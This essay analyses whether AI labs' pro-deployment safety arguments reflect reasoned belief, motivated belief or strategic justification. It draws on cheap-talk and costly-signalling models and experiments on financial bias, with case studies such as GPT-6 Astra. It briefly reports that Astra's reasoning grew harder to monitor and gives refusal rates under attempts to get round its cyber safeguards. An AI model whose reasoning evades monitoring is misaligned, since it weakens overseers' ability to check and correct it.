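# Telling Sincere Safety Reasoning from Motivated Justification in AI Labs

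## The safety arguments for deploying AI, and what it means to hold them sincerely

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders publicly warn that the technology could do enormous harm while competing to build and sell it. They reconcile the two with pro-deployment safety arguments, meaning claims that releasing AI, or building it quickly, lowers risk compared with holding back. These arguments also justify the speed that investors and customers reward, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the labs accept them on their merits.

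The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, and described helping defenders find and fix such flaws as a "central pillar" of its approach to safety. The rollout began two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor, but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, presented it as the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world (aligned meaning, roughly,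 that it does what people intend), which is both a safety claim and a sales pitch. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was telling customers it had overtaken Anthropic.

OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks and restricted its strongest cyber functions, and it gave something up by doing so. But a company that cared only about revenue might have done the same to avoid a scandal, so the episode fits more than one account of OpenAI's motives.

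### Five arguments in the labs' own texts

Most of the safety arguments for deploying AI go back to two 2023 essays, *Planning for AGI and beyond* by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*. Altman uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems generally smarter than humans. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, added a case for openness in 2024. Each argument justifies something a company already wants to do, but also implies something it would rather not do. When that happens, someone who believes the argument should act differently from someone who merely finds it useful.

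Altman's main argument is that OpenAI needs to learn from real use. Testing inside a lab misses much of what the public will try, so OpenAI releases weaker systems first, sees how they fail while the harm is still limited, and corrects the next one. He wanted to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". This approach is usually called iterative deployment, and it makes every product launch a kind of safety research. OpenAI still reasons this way. *Built for broad benefit* (2026) describes the years after OpenAI became a product company as a time of deploying systems and learning from how people used them. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that this suits the company's commercial strategy. But the argument doesn't support launching a new model before the lab has understood the last one. A lab that believed the argument would therefore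 space releases by how long the learning takes, and would stop once a failure could no longer be undone. Altman accepted the last point, writing that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. Anthropic's essay also points to a gap in the reasoning, since many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and experience with weaker models may not transfer to those.

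The argument about time to adapt resembles this one, except that society does the learning. Altman wrote that a gradual transition lets people, policymakers and institutions understand what is happening, adjust the economy and put regulation in place. That justifies early and wide release to the public, which is also how a company wins a market. But legislatures take years to act, so anyone who takes the argument seriously should want long intervals between large steps. They should also welcome the regulation those intervals are meant to allow, including regulation that binds their own company. Altman went some way towards this too, since he thought that slowing down might matter for society's sake even if no technical problem required it.

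An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could produce a sudden jump in capability after a delay. In an essay reproduced in the Alignment Forum thread *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman distinguishes how soon AGI arrives ("timelines") from how fast far more powerful systems follow it ("takeoff"). He writes that "many of us think" the safest combination is an early arrival and a slow takeoff, partly because an early arrival leaves less of a computing overhang.

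A little arithmetic shows the mechanism. Anthropic's essay put the growth in computation behind the largest models in the mid-2010s at tenfold a year. Suppose that all labs stopped training larger models for two years while the available computing power kept growing at that rate. The first lab to resume could take a hundredfold step at once, where the world would otherwise have seen two tenfold steps with a year to react to each. In general, if available computing power multiplies by *g* each year and the pause lasts *T* years, the jump is *g* to the power *T*. (A hundredfold is probably too high, since some of that growth came from rising budgets, and a pause might freeze budgets.)

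This argument justifies training bigger models now. But the size of the jump depends on how fast computing power grows as well as how long the pause lasts. If computing power only doubled each year, the same two-year pause would leave a fourfold jump. So anyone who believes the overhang argument should not want computing power to grow faster, and a lab that cites overhang while pressing for more chips and data centres is adding to the problem it warns about. A defender can correctly reply that no gap opens as long as labs use the chips as they arrive, but then each year of building makes any later pause riskier, whoever imposes it. Altman acknowledged in his essay that at some point it may be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast their computing power grows.

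Astral Codex Ten's blog analysis, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, discusses another objection, that faster progress now "burns timeline", using up years that people could have spent preparing. OpenAI answers that researchers and governments prepare better when they have concrete systems in front of them. The dispute depends on whether a year with strong models is worth more to safety research than a year without them, and neither essay includes a measurement of this.

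Critics of the labs distrust the falling-behind argument most, partly because any company that thinks well of itself can use it. The argument is that a careful developer who slows down hands the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic argues that a safety-minded organisation has to build frontier models itself, because some dangers may appear only in the largest models, some safety methods work only on them, and paid access to another company's model does not allow the necessary research. Its premise that powerful AI is coming regardless appears in a passage that refers readers to "our core views" and calls Anthropic's strategy a "calculated bet"; a commenter on a technology forum, kouteiheika, quoted the passage to mock it. Zuckerberg applies the argument to countries. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he warned that any policy delaying American releases, "even by a month",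 could add significant risk to American leadership.

This reasoning justifies raising large sums, training at the frontier, selling the results to pay for it, and opposing rules that bind only one's own lab. It does not justify opposing rules that bind everyone, because it is an argument only against slowing down alone. Someone who believes it should strongly support a verifiable common limit. A lead also improves safety only if the leader at some point uses it to slow down. Anthropic's essay is fairly open about the downsides. It says that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that the company kept its first Claude model, trained in spring 2022, for research until the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. It also describes a pessimistic scenario in which safety proves unsolvable and Anthropic's job becomes to prove this and sound the alarm.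 Few commercial firms have published a condition under which they should argue against their own product. Anthropic undertook to assume that it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

Meta is the main company arguing that AI is safer when models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their numerical parameters. When Zuckerberg published a letter in favour of such models in 2024, The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the competition with a free product. His 2026 essay argues that more people can find and repair weaknesses in a widely available system, that defenders with more computing power get more out of the same model than attackers do, and that openness keeps any single company, government or AI from holding power that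 nobody can check. Meta can afford to give models away because it makes its money from advertising. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* put that revenue at $59.36 billion a quarter and counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay.

If the danger is that a few labs control the strongest systems, then the case for openness grows with a model's power, and Meta should be most eager to release its best model. Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. But a year earlier he had cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for restraint (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*), and in the 2026 essay he promises only to resume releasing "some" open models. On biological weapons, he proposed adjusting the strategy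 if harmful examples emerge. Adjusting it later would not remove the copies people already have, since, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pointed out in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), nobody can withdraw weights after release.

### Reasoned belief, motivated belief and strategic justification

Suppose three executives all say that a pause would build up a dangerous overhang. The first has studied how computing power accumulates and would drop the claim if she learned that a pause would stop the accumulation too. Her belief is reasoned, because it rests on evidence and arguments and can change when they do. The second believes the claim just as firmly, but he came across it in the week when his company needed to launch, accepted it after one reading, and has since examined only the objections he knew how to answer. His belief is sincere but motivated, because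 it was shaped by what is convenient. The third thinks the claim is nonsense and uses it as a strategic justification, repeating it because legislators find it persuasive.

Only the person who uses a safety argument strategically, without believing it, is insincere. Someone with a motivated belief would honestly say that he means it. Much public argument about the labs goes wrong here, because critics allege lying and defenders vouch for the honesty of people they know, who may be honest and still have motivated beliefs. A reasoned belief would change if the facts changed and the money stayed the same, whereas a motivated belief would change if the money changed and the facts stayed the same. Strategic justification shows up as a difference between what someone says in public and what they say to people they trust. Outsiders can seldom vary the facts or the money, so they have to rely on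 substitutes, such as actions that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who didn't believe the argument.

Beliefs usually mix sincere and motivated reasoning, and the labs allow for this in their own writing. Anthropic wrote of its forecast of rapid progress that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". Altman acknowledged that profit can distort a decision to release when he wrote that OpenAI capped its shareholders' returns so that the company would have no incentive to chase unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

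Hiring is a further complication, because people who find the seat-at-the-frontier argument convincing apply to Anthropic, while people who consider it a rationalisation mostly work elsewhere. Even if each employee reached the view by honest reasoning, before having any stake in it, agreement inside the company would reflect how it recruits and be very weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### Whether a company can believe anything

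A claim about what a company believes can mean several things, because a company is made up of many people. "OpenAI believes in iterative deployment" could mean that most employees believe in it, that the few people who decide on releases do, or that the company has adopted it as an official position. It could also mean that the idea governs what the company does, so that budgets and launch dates would be different without it. Some of these can be true while others are false. For example, a statement can stay on a website after the people who believed it have left, or employees can sincerely believe in an idea while investors set the company's schedule.

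The labs' wording reflects some of this. Altman attributed the overhang view to "many of us", and Anthropic's essay uses the same phrase and mentions internal disagreement about forecasts. Meta's position is easier to attribute to one person, since Zuckerberg controls the company and signs its philosophy "Mark". He has said that its independent board will now approve the safety criteria for releases, so Meta's position could eventually differ from his own.

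OpenAI's stance on open models in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company's safety arguments are sincere. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were jointly warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Five days later, OpenAI was among the signatories of an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A company can consistently believe that open models are risky and oppose restricting them. Different people at OpenAI may also have been pursuing different aims, and the company may have held no single belief about open models.

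An organisation can take a motivated position even if none of its members reasons in a motivated way. Suppose a lab's researchers honestly disagree about whether to release a model, and the leadership picks which of their memos becomes the blog post. Each memo states its author's sincere, reasoned belief, but the selection follows revenue. For an outsider, the most useful way to define a company's belief in an argument is therefore by whether the argument changes what the company does. Outsiders can observe this only where the argument and revenue favour different actions, as they may over spacing launches or supporting a common limit.

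### What a bad motive does and does not show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. The dispute over open models shows why this is a mistake. Meta profits if people believe that broad access to AI favours defenders over attackers. Companies that sell access to closed models profit if people doubt it. Amodei does doubt it, although he denies wanting to shield his business from competition. Companies profit from both the claim and its denial, and one of the two must be true, so profiting from a claim doesn't make it false.

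A commenter in the Alignment Forum thread on Altman's essay handled the problem well. They wrote that they would not be surprised if the overhang argument were a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway, but they still took it at face value. They argued that early arrival helps coordination only if the developer works at coordination, and that the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race and made coordination worse. This objection does not depend on Altman's motives.

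Motive also matters because outsiders cannot check much of what the labs tell them. Anyone can examine the overhang argument, because its premises are public, but outsiders cannot easily rerun the tests behind *Path to Astra*. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Readers have to take such figures on trust, along with OpenAI's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and how far they should trust a lab depends partly on what it gains from being believed. A lab with a motive can skew its findings without saying anything false, by running the tests that are likely to come out well or by stopping once it likes the answer. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra had become harder to monitor is some evidence against this suspicion, since the company could have kept it for the technical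 documents.

People should discount a safety claim when they suspect the motive behind it. If a company would call its model safe whether or not it was, the statement is not evidence that the model is safe or that it is dangerous, and listeners have to look for other evidence.

Motive also affects what a company will do next. Altman's promise to change course if the balance of risks shifted is much more credible if OpenAI's leaders hold their view because of the evidence than if they hold it because it benefits them. People who benefit from a view like this tend to conclude that the balance has not shifted yet. OpenAI said in its overview that it takes Astra's declining monitorability seriously and is still investigating, but it did not say there how much further decline would lead it to hold back a release.

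## When a statement or an action is evidence of sincerity

When a lab's chief executive says that releasing AI makes it safer, an outsider cannot observe whether he believes it, but can ask how likely he would have been to say it if he didn't. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it was. If people who hold a belief for good reasons would take some action 60% of the time, and people who merely profess it would do so 5% of the time, then seeing the action multiplies the odds in favour of good reasons by twelve. If both groups would take it equally often, the ratio is one and the odds do not change.

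### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real lab, so the numbers below are invented and show only how the reasoning works. An executive might hold the pro-deployment argument as a reasoned belief, a motivated belief or a strategic justification, and each possibility starts with a probability of one third. She says that "deployment is safer". Later her argument implies that she should support something against her interests, such as a bill with a real chance of passing that would slow every lab, including hers. She either supports it or doesn't.

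The updated probability of each hypothesis is its starting probability times the chance of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses. The chances of supporting the bill under the three hypotheses are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, which add up to 0.85. If the starting probabilities are equal, the updated probability of the first hypothesis is 0.6 divided by 0.85, or about 0.71.

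| What she does | Chance if reasoned | Chance if motivated | Chance if strategic | Updated belief (reasoned / motivated / strategic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "deployment is safer" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.32 |
| Accepts the expensive implication | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.24 / 0.06 |
| Declines it | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.19 / 0.37 / 0.44 |

The statement is very weak evidence, because all three kinds of executive would make it. Supporting the bill is much stronger evidence, though mostly against the strategic reading. It favours the reasoned reading over the strategic one by twelve to one, but over the motivated one by only three to one. Declining to support the bill is weaker evidence than supporting it, since even a reasoned believer might think it badly drafted, which is why her chance of supporting it is 0.6 and not 0.95.

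People who start with different probabilities will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. A critic who begins at 10% reasoned, 30% motivated and 60% strategic moves to 40%, 40% and 20% when the executive supports the bill. A defender who begins at 60%, 30% and 10% moves to about 85%, 14% and 1%. But both now think "reasoned" is more likely than they did before, and they could have agreed beforehand on how strongly support for the bill would count as evidence.

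### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk when making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off, whether or not it is true. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982, using a game in which one person knows something and a second, who doesn't, acts on what the first says. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) show that such a game always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener learns nothing from the words. An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior that neither side can gain from changing alone. If the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is, babbling is the only equilibrium. A lab that wants permission to launch in every circumstance is in that position when it tells a regulator that launching is safe.

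Talk can carry information when the two sides' interests partly coincide, and a simple version of the Crawford and Sobel model shows how much. Suppose the danger of a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the AI model is dangerous. The lab knows the danger and also wants strict rules for dangerous models, since it would suffer in a disaster too, but it wants them slightly looser than the regulator does, by an amount β. Each side dislikes rules that are too strict for it as much as rules that are too loose by the same amount.

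The lab can't credibly report the exact number, because the regulator knows the lab would understate it. It can credibly choose between two words. Suppose it says "low" for any danger up to some point *x* and "high" above it. The regulator responds with the middle of the range, which is *x*/2 for "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "high". The lab will use the words honestly only if, when its model is exactly at *x*, it is equally happy with either word. Its preferred strictness there, *x* − β, must therefore be halfway between the two responses, which gives *x* = ½ + 2β. If β is 0.1, the lab says "low" for every danger up to 0.7 and "high" above that. When β reaches 0.25, *x* reaches 1, so the lab never says "high" and the regulator learns nothing.

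A worrying statement from an interested party is therefore consistent with a narrower range of possibilities than a reassuring one. By this reasoning, OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor deserves more weight than its claim that Astra was the most aligned model in the world. This holds only as long as the admission hurts the lab. Some customers may take a warning about a model's power as a recommendation, which would give the lab a reason to issue the warning whether or not it is true.

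People in experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages were less informative in groups whose senders and receivers had less similar preferences.

Many statements by labs are not pure cheap talk, though. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik puts cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end are claims that a listener can verify, where the speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie. "We believe in iterative deployment" is close to cheap talk, since nobody could prove it false. The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra is closer to the verifiable end, because a leak or an outside tester could expose a false figure. Claims in a share prospectus are closer still, because investors can sue over them.

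### When an action is costly enough

If words are weak evidence, some actions may be better evidence. The economist Michael Spence explained why in 1973 with an example from the job market. Employers cannot see directly which applicants are able. If a degree takes able people less effort than it takes others, employers can set a level of education that only able people find worth reaching. Employers can then identify them by the degree, even if it taught them nothing. An action like this is called a costly signal. It is informative because it would take too much effort for someone without the quality in question.

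In Spence's example, the cost differs between the two kinds of applicant. A three-month launch delay costs a sincere lab and an insincere one about the same, but the sincere lab also benefits from the delay because it cares about the safety it produces. Let *b* be what a lab gains if outsiders believe it is sincere, *c* what the action costs, and *v* what the safety result is worth to a sincere lab. Suppose outsiders will believe that any lab that takes the action is sincere.

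- An insincere lab acts if *b* is greater than *c*.
- A sincere lab acts if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*.

The action distinguishes the two labs only if the sincere one would take it and the insincere one would not, so *c* has to be between *b* and *b* + *v*.

Suppose being believed is worth $2 billion to any lab, and the safety result is worth another $3 billion to a lab that cares about safety. Every lab would accept a delay costing $1 billion for its reputation, so accepting it isn't evidence of sincerity. Only a sincere lab would accept a delay costing $4 billion. No lab would accept one costing $6 billion, so refusing it isn't evidence of insincerity. Critics who would be satisfied only if a lab shut itself down may be asking for something that costs more than *b* + *v*, the combined value of being believed and of the safety result.

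They can reasonably reply that if a lab says the survival of civilisation is at stake, it has implied that *v* is enormous, so few sacrifices should be too large. But *v* is the value of what this particular action would achieve, and according to the falling-behind argument, a lab that pauses alone achieves very little. The reply is much stronger when the lab refuses a limit that would also bind its rivals.

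Anything that raises *b* can make an informative action uninformative. If the lab in the example is about to sell shares and investors will pay more for a company they trust, *b* might rise from $2 billion to $4.5 billion. The $4 billion delay would then be worth it for an insincere lab too, and an informative sacrifice would have to cost between $4.5 billion and $7.5 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported in June 2026 that both companies had published warnings about fast-moving AI and filed confidential papers to go public within the same fortnight. Good conduct in such a period may be meant to impress investors as well as other audiences, but the timing doesn't prove that the warnings were insincere, and warnings can also put investors off.

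Recruitment raises *b* in the same way. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling highly intelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 with a public complaint about the resources his team received, and joined Anthropic within the month (Fortune 2024). In February 2026 OpenAI hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic, and Altman said the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight" (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). If scarce researchers prefer employers who seem careful, seeming careful is worth a lot of money. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar point about reputation in general, saying Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Her charge could be true even of a sincere lab, since a sincere lab also gains *b*.

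So far *b* has been the same for both kinds of lab, but it may differ. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because trust gives it time to become dominant, so it will copy any sacrifice the restrained state makes. A lab that planned to exploit a lenient regulator could likewise gain more from trust than a lab that would have behaved well anyway. If the insincere lab in the example could gain $6 billion from trust, no action would distinguish the two, because the sincere lab will never pay more than $5 billion. The parallel is imperfect because Patell and Guest are considering a prize so large that ordinary penalties hardly matter, but the labs describe their own prize in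 similar terms.

### "Decoding Intentions" and the quarrel at OpenAI

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI in a report called *Decoding Intentions*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They wrote mainly for governments trying to read the intentions of other governments and of companies. Their summary defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down, and it distinguishes four mechanisms, each with examples from AI:

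- **Tying hands** means committing oneself publicly so that breaking the promise later is expensive, for instance by pledging to test and evaluate models.
- **Sunk costs** fall at the start, like large investments in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, like continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs** fall at the start too, but the sender can recover them over time depending on how they act. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily.

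CSET's definition best fits the first mechanism, tying hands. A company that breaks a public promise is penalized, whereas a company that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it goes on to behave well. Patell and Guest, who use the same four categories, make this their main objection to sunk and installment costs, which give the sender no reason to keep its word. Tying hands does give a reason, provided that somebody will punish a breach. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. It is equally doubtful that shareholders would punish a lab for dropping a promise that had become unprofitable, though employees and customters might. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, as when a state places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment, but they note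 that such schemes have little precedent.

The report's case study of companies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4 that described the model's risks and the company's tests. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the card had worked poorly as a signal of commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. They counted Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up possible future revenue, and thought the delay made its commitment to safety more credible.

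The separating condition makes the Claude case less clear, because it depends on the cost Anthropic expected when it decided to delay the release. Nobody knew in 2022 how well chatbots would sell, and OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. In hindsight Anthropic gave up a great deal, but at the time it may have expected to give up rather little. As a new company founded by people who had left OpenAI, it also had much to gain from looking more careful than OpenAI. The delay is still better evidence of sincerity than the essay that described it, but how much better depends on revenue forecasts that outsiders haven't seen. CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions* allows for some of this, warning that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

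Toner was also a director of OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the comparison. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Altman reprimanded her and wrote in an email that the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relayed a *New Yorker* account that Altman set directors against one another to force her out. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he was back within five days. In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had misled the board, and TechCrunch reported that he had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Musk's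 lawyers also cited Toner's testimony when they attacked Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

How much the paper mattered is uncertain. Willison (2023) quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who considered it a pretext because removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority that could appoint new directors. Toner has said that the press overplayed the paper and that the board was already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal when the dispute broke out.

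Altman's email doesn't separate the three hypotheses very well, because a chief executive would resent a director's criticism during a federal investigation whether or not they sincerely believed in OpenAI's approach. But the email is some evidence about *b*. If Altman thought a few pages in a think-tank report could damage the company, he thought its reputation for safety was worth a lot.

### Where the method misleads

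Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the observations are independent, given the hypothesis. Suppose that in one month a lab delays a launch, restricts its riskiest features and publishes an unflattering report about itself, and that each action has the same chances as supporting the bill in the example (0.6, 0.2 and 0.05). Multiplying the ratios for all three raises the probability of reasoned belief from one third to 96%. But if all three follow from a single decision, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 71%. If the decision followed an incident so embarrassing that any company would have done the same, even the first is weak evidence. Critics can make the same mistake with the accounts of Altman's dealings with his board, because the newspapers' unnamed insiders and the witnesses at the trial may include some of the same people.

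Picking examples causes a similar problem. Suppose a purely strategic lab makes a visible sacrifice on only 5% of the occasions that call for one. Over twenty independent occasions, it has a 64% chance of making at least one, so a defender who points to one sacrifice is citing something that most strategic labs could also show. A critic who points to one refusal has the same problem, because a reasoned believer who makes the sacrifice 60% of the time will almost certainly refuse at least once in twenty occasions. Both would have to count all the occasions, including the ones that made no news.

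Labs also read what outsiders write about them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats a signal's meaning as emerging from how a community uses it rather than being fixed by its literal content. Once journalists and regulators treat a delayed launch as a mark of seriousness, companies have a reason to delay launches visibly, and a delay becomes less reliable evidence of seriousness. If the strategic executive in the example learns that people are watching the bill, and her chance of supporting it rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the probability of reasoned belief given support for the bill falls from 71% to 46%.

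Sincerity is even easier to imitate when outsiders cannot see what a lab gives up. A lab can present a delay as a safety measure when the model wasn't ready anyway. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave access to selected partners. An outsider would have needed to know what wide sales would have earned and what the publicity was worth before treating this as strong evidence of sincerity.

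Signals also become less reliable over time. Patell and Guest point out that standard signalling models assume the sender's character stays fixed, whereas governments get new leaders and existing leaders change their minds. Companies change too. Toner and McCauley left OpenAI's board when Altman returned, so anything the company's earlier conduct had shown about its directors' intentions was soon out of date.

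The motivated believer is the hardest case, because he means what he says. He values the safety result, so for him *v* is greater than zero, and he may make a sacrifice that no strategist would. The separating condition therefore distinguishes people who believe the argument from people who don't, but does much less to distinguish good reasons from convenient ones. The example assumed that the motivated executive would usually find some reason why this bill was the wrong one, and so gave her only a 20% chance of supporting it. If she would support it half the time, the result is 52% reasoned, 43% motivated and 4% strategic, so her sacrifice would nearly rule out cynicism but leave the other two explanations almost equally likely. Experimenters have studied in laboratories how readily money biases sincere judgement.

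## Experiments on how financial stakes change what people conclude

Money can bias people who are trying to be honest. Experimenters can measure this effect by controlling when people learn which conclusion would earn them money. Suppose people are randomly assigned to two groups that read the same evidence. One group learns its financial stake before reading and the other learns it afterwards, so both end up with the same information. If their conclusions differ, knowing the stake early must have changed how people took in the evidence.

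### Bargainers who learn their side early or late

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) examined why legal disputes often end in expensive trials when both sides would do better to settle. In the experiment, 94 pairs of students read the same materials from a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 after a collision with a car. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus if the guess was close. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the case, and half learned them after.

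When the students knew their sides first, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their sides afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. The guesses were private and the students earned more for accurate ones, so exaggerating to get a better deal can't explain the gap. The students seem to have believed their own numbers, which makes this motivated belief and not strategic justification.

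Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information. In experiments they described, telling students about the bias beforehand did not narrow the gap between the two sides' guesses. Making them list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, cutting the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. So Anthropic's remark that its work on AI may have biased its forecasts is only mildly reassuring, since people can know about a bias and still have it. A lab would come closer to what helped the students by regularly writing out the best case against releasing its own model.

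Babcock and Loewenstein also reviewed a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to compare local salaries with those in districts that supported its own position. The negotiators had real money at stake, but they weren't randomly assigned to sides, and some may have chosen their comparisons as a bargaining tactic.

### Advisers on commission

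A lab that tells the public its product is safe is in some ways more like an adviser than a bargainer, because the public depends on its judgement. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) found that advisers were more biased when they learned about a commission before judging a product than when they learned about it afterwards. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reported a larger series of experiments with 9,323 advisers.

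In their game, an adviser recommends product A or product B to a client who knows nothing about them. Product A has a 60% chance of paying the client $2, so it is worth $1.20 on average. Product B has either an 80% or a 40% chance of paying $2, depending on a coin toss the adviser can't see. The adviser sees one sample payout from B and earns a 15-cent commission if she recommends a particular one of the two products. If the sample is nothing, the probability that B has the 80% chance falls from a half to a quarter, and B is worth only $1.00 on average. An adviser with a commission on B must then choose between 15 cents for herself and an average of 20 cents for her client.

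Saccardo and Serra-Garcia first randomly assigned 299 advisers to see either the commission or the sample first. Those who saw the sample first were more likely to recommend what was best for the client. When the commission and the client's interest pointed the same way, the order made no difference. Inattention may explain some of the effect, since people pay more attention to what they see first, and an adviser who barely noticed the sample has no reason to turn down the commission. But the advisers' beliefs about B also changed less after an inconvenient sample than after a convenient one, which inattention alone wouldn't produce.

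In later rounds the advisers could choose the order themselves. Among 712 people who said they worked in finance or law, 55% chose to see the sample first, compared with 45% of a general online group. When one order or the other cost five cents, 30% paid to see the sample first and 41% paid to see the commission first. When there was a conflict of interest and people got the order they had chosen, those who had asked for the commission first recommended the product that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked for the sample first. When people didn't get the order they had chosen, the gap disappeared. So some people look for conditions that make a profitable opinion easier to hold, and those conditions affect their advice even though they chose them.

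Raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of the order, but only 110 advisers played at the highest stakes, and the commission there was still about $15. Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) have registered a laboratory replication under the same title, due to finish in February 2027. Advisers will play several rounds and both sides will see all the information, so the study should show whether people learn to correct the bias.

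### What it would take to test a lab this way

To copy these designs, an outsider would need to know what a lab's decision-makers thought about some safety question, such as whether a pause would raise the risk, both before and after the company granted them equity. Because people's opinions about AI change as the technology does, the outsider would also need a comparison group who followed the same news without receiving a stake.

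Suppose 40% of a lab's new employees thought before joining that a pause would be dangerous, and 60% thought so a year later. If agreement rose from 40% to 55% among similar people who didn't join, only 5 of the 20 points could be due to joining. Those 5 points might also come from working among people who held the view rather than from the money. The comparison would be better if something arbitrary, such as a cut-off date for a share grant, decided who received the financial stake.

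Outsiders rarely have any of this. The closest substitute in the public record is what lab leaders said before they founded or joined their companies, but they chose to do so, so their financial stakes weren't randomly assigned.

A lab could run a version of the test itself by asking reviewers to write down whether a model's test results justify release before telling them the planned launch date or the expected revenue, then asking again afterwards. This would limit the bias as well as measure it, although reviewers who own shares would still know they had a financial stake.

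### Bias or different starting points

Outside an experiment, an executive who plays down a worrying test result may not be biased. If she had good reasons to think the model was safe, one bad result should still leave her more confident than a critic who had always doubted it. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) formalizes this objection. In a natural model of how wishes and evidence combine, every person whose wishes influence her beliefs has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone who starts from a different belief, updates on evidence correctly, and agrees with her after any evidence.

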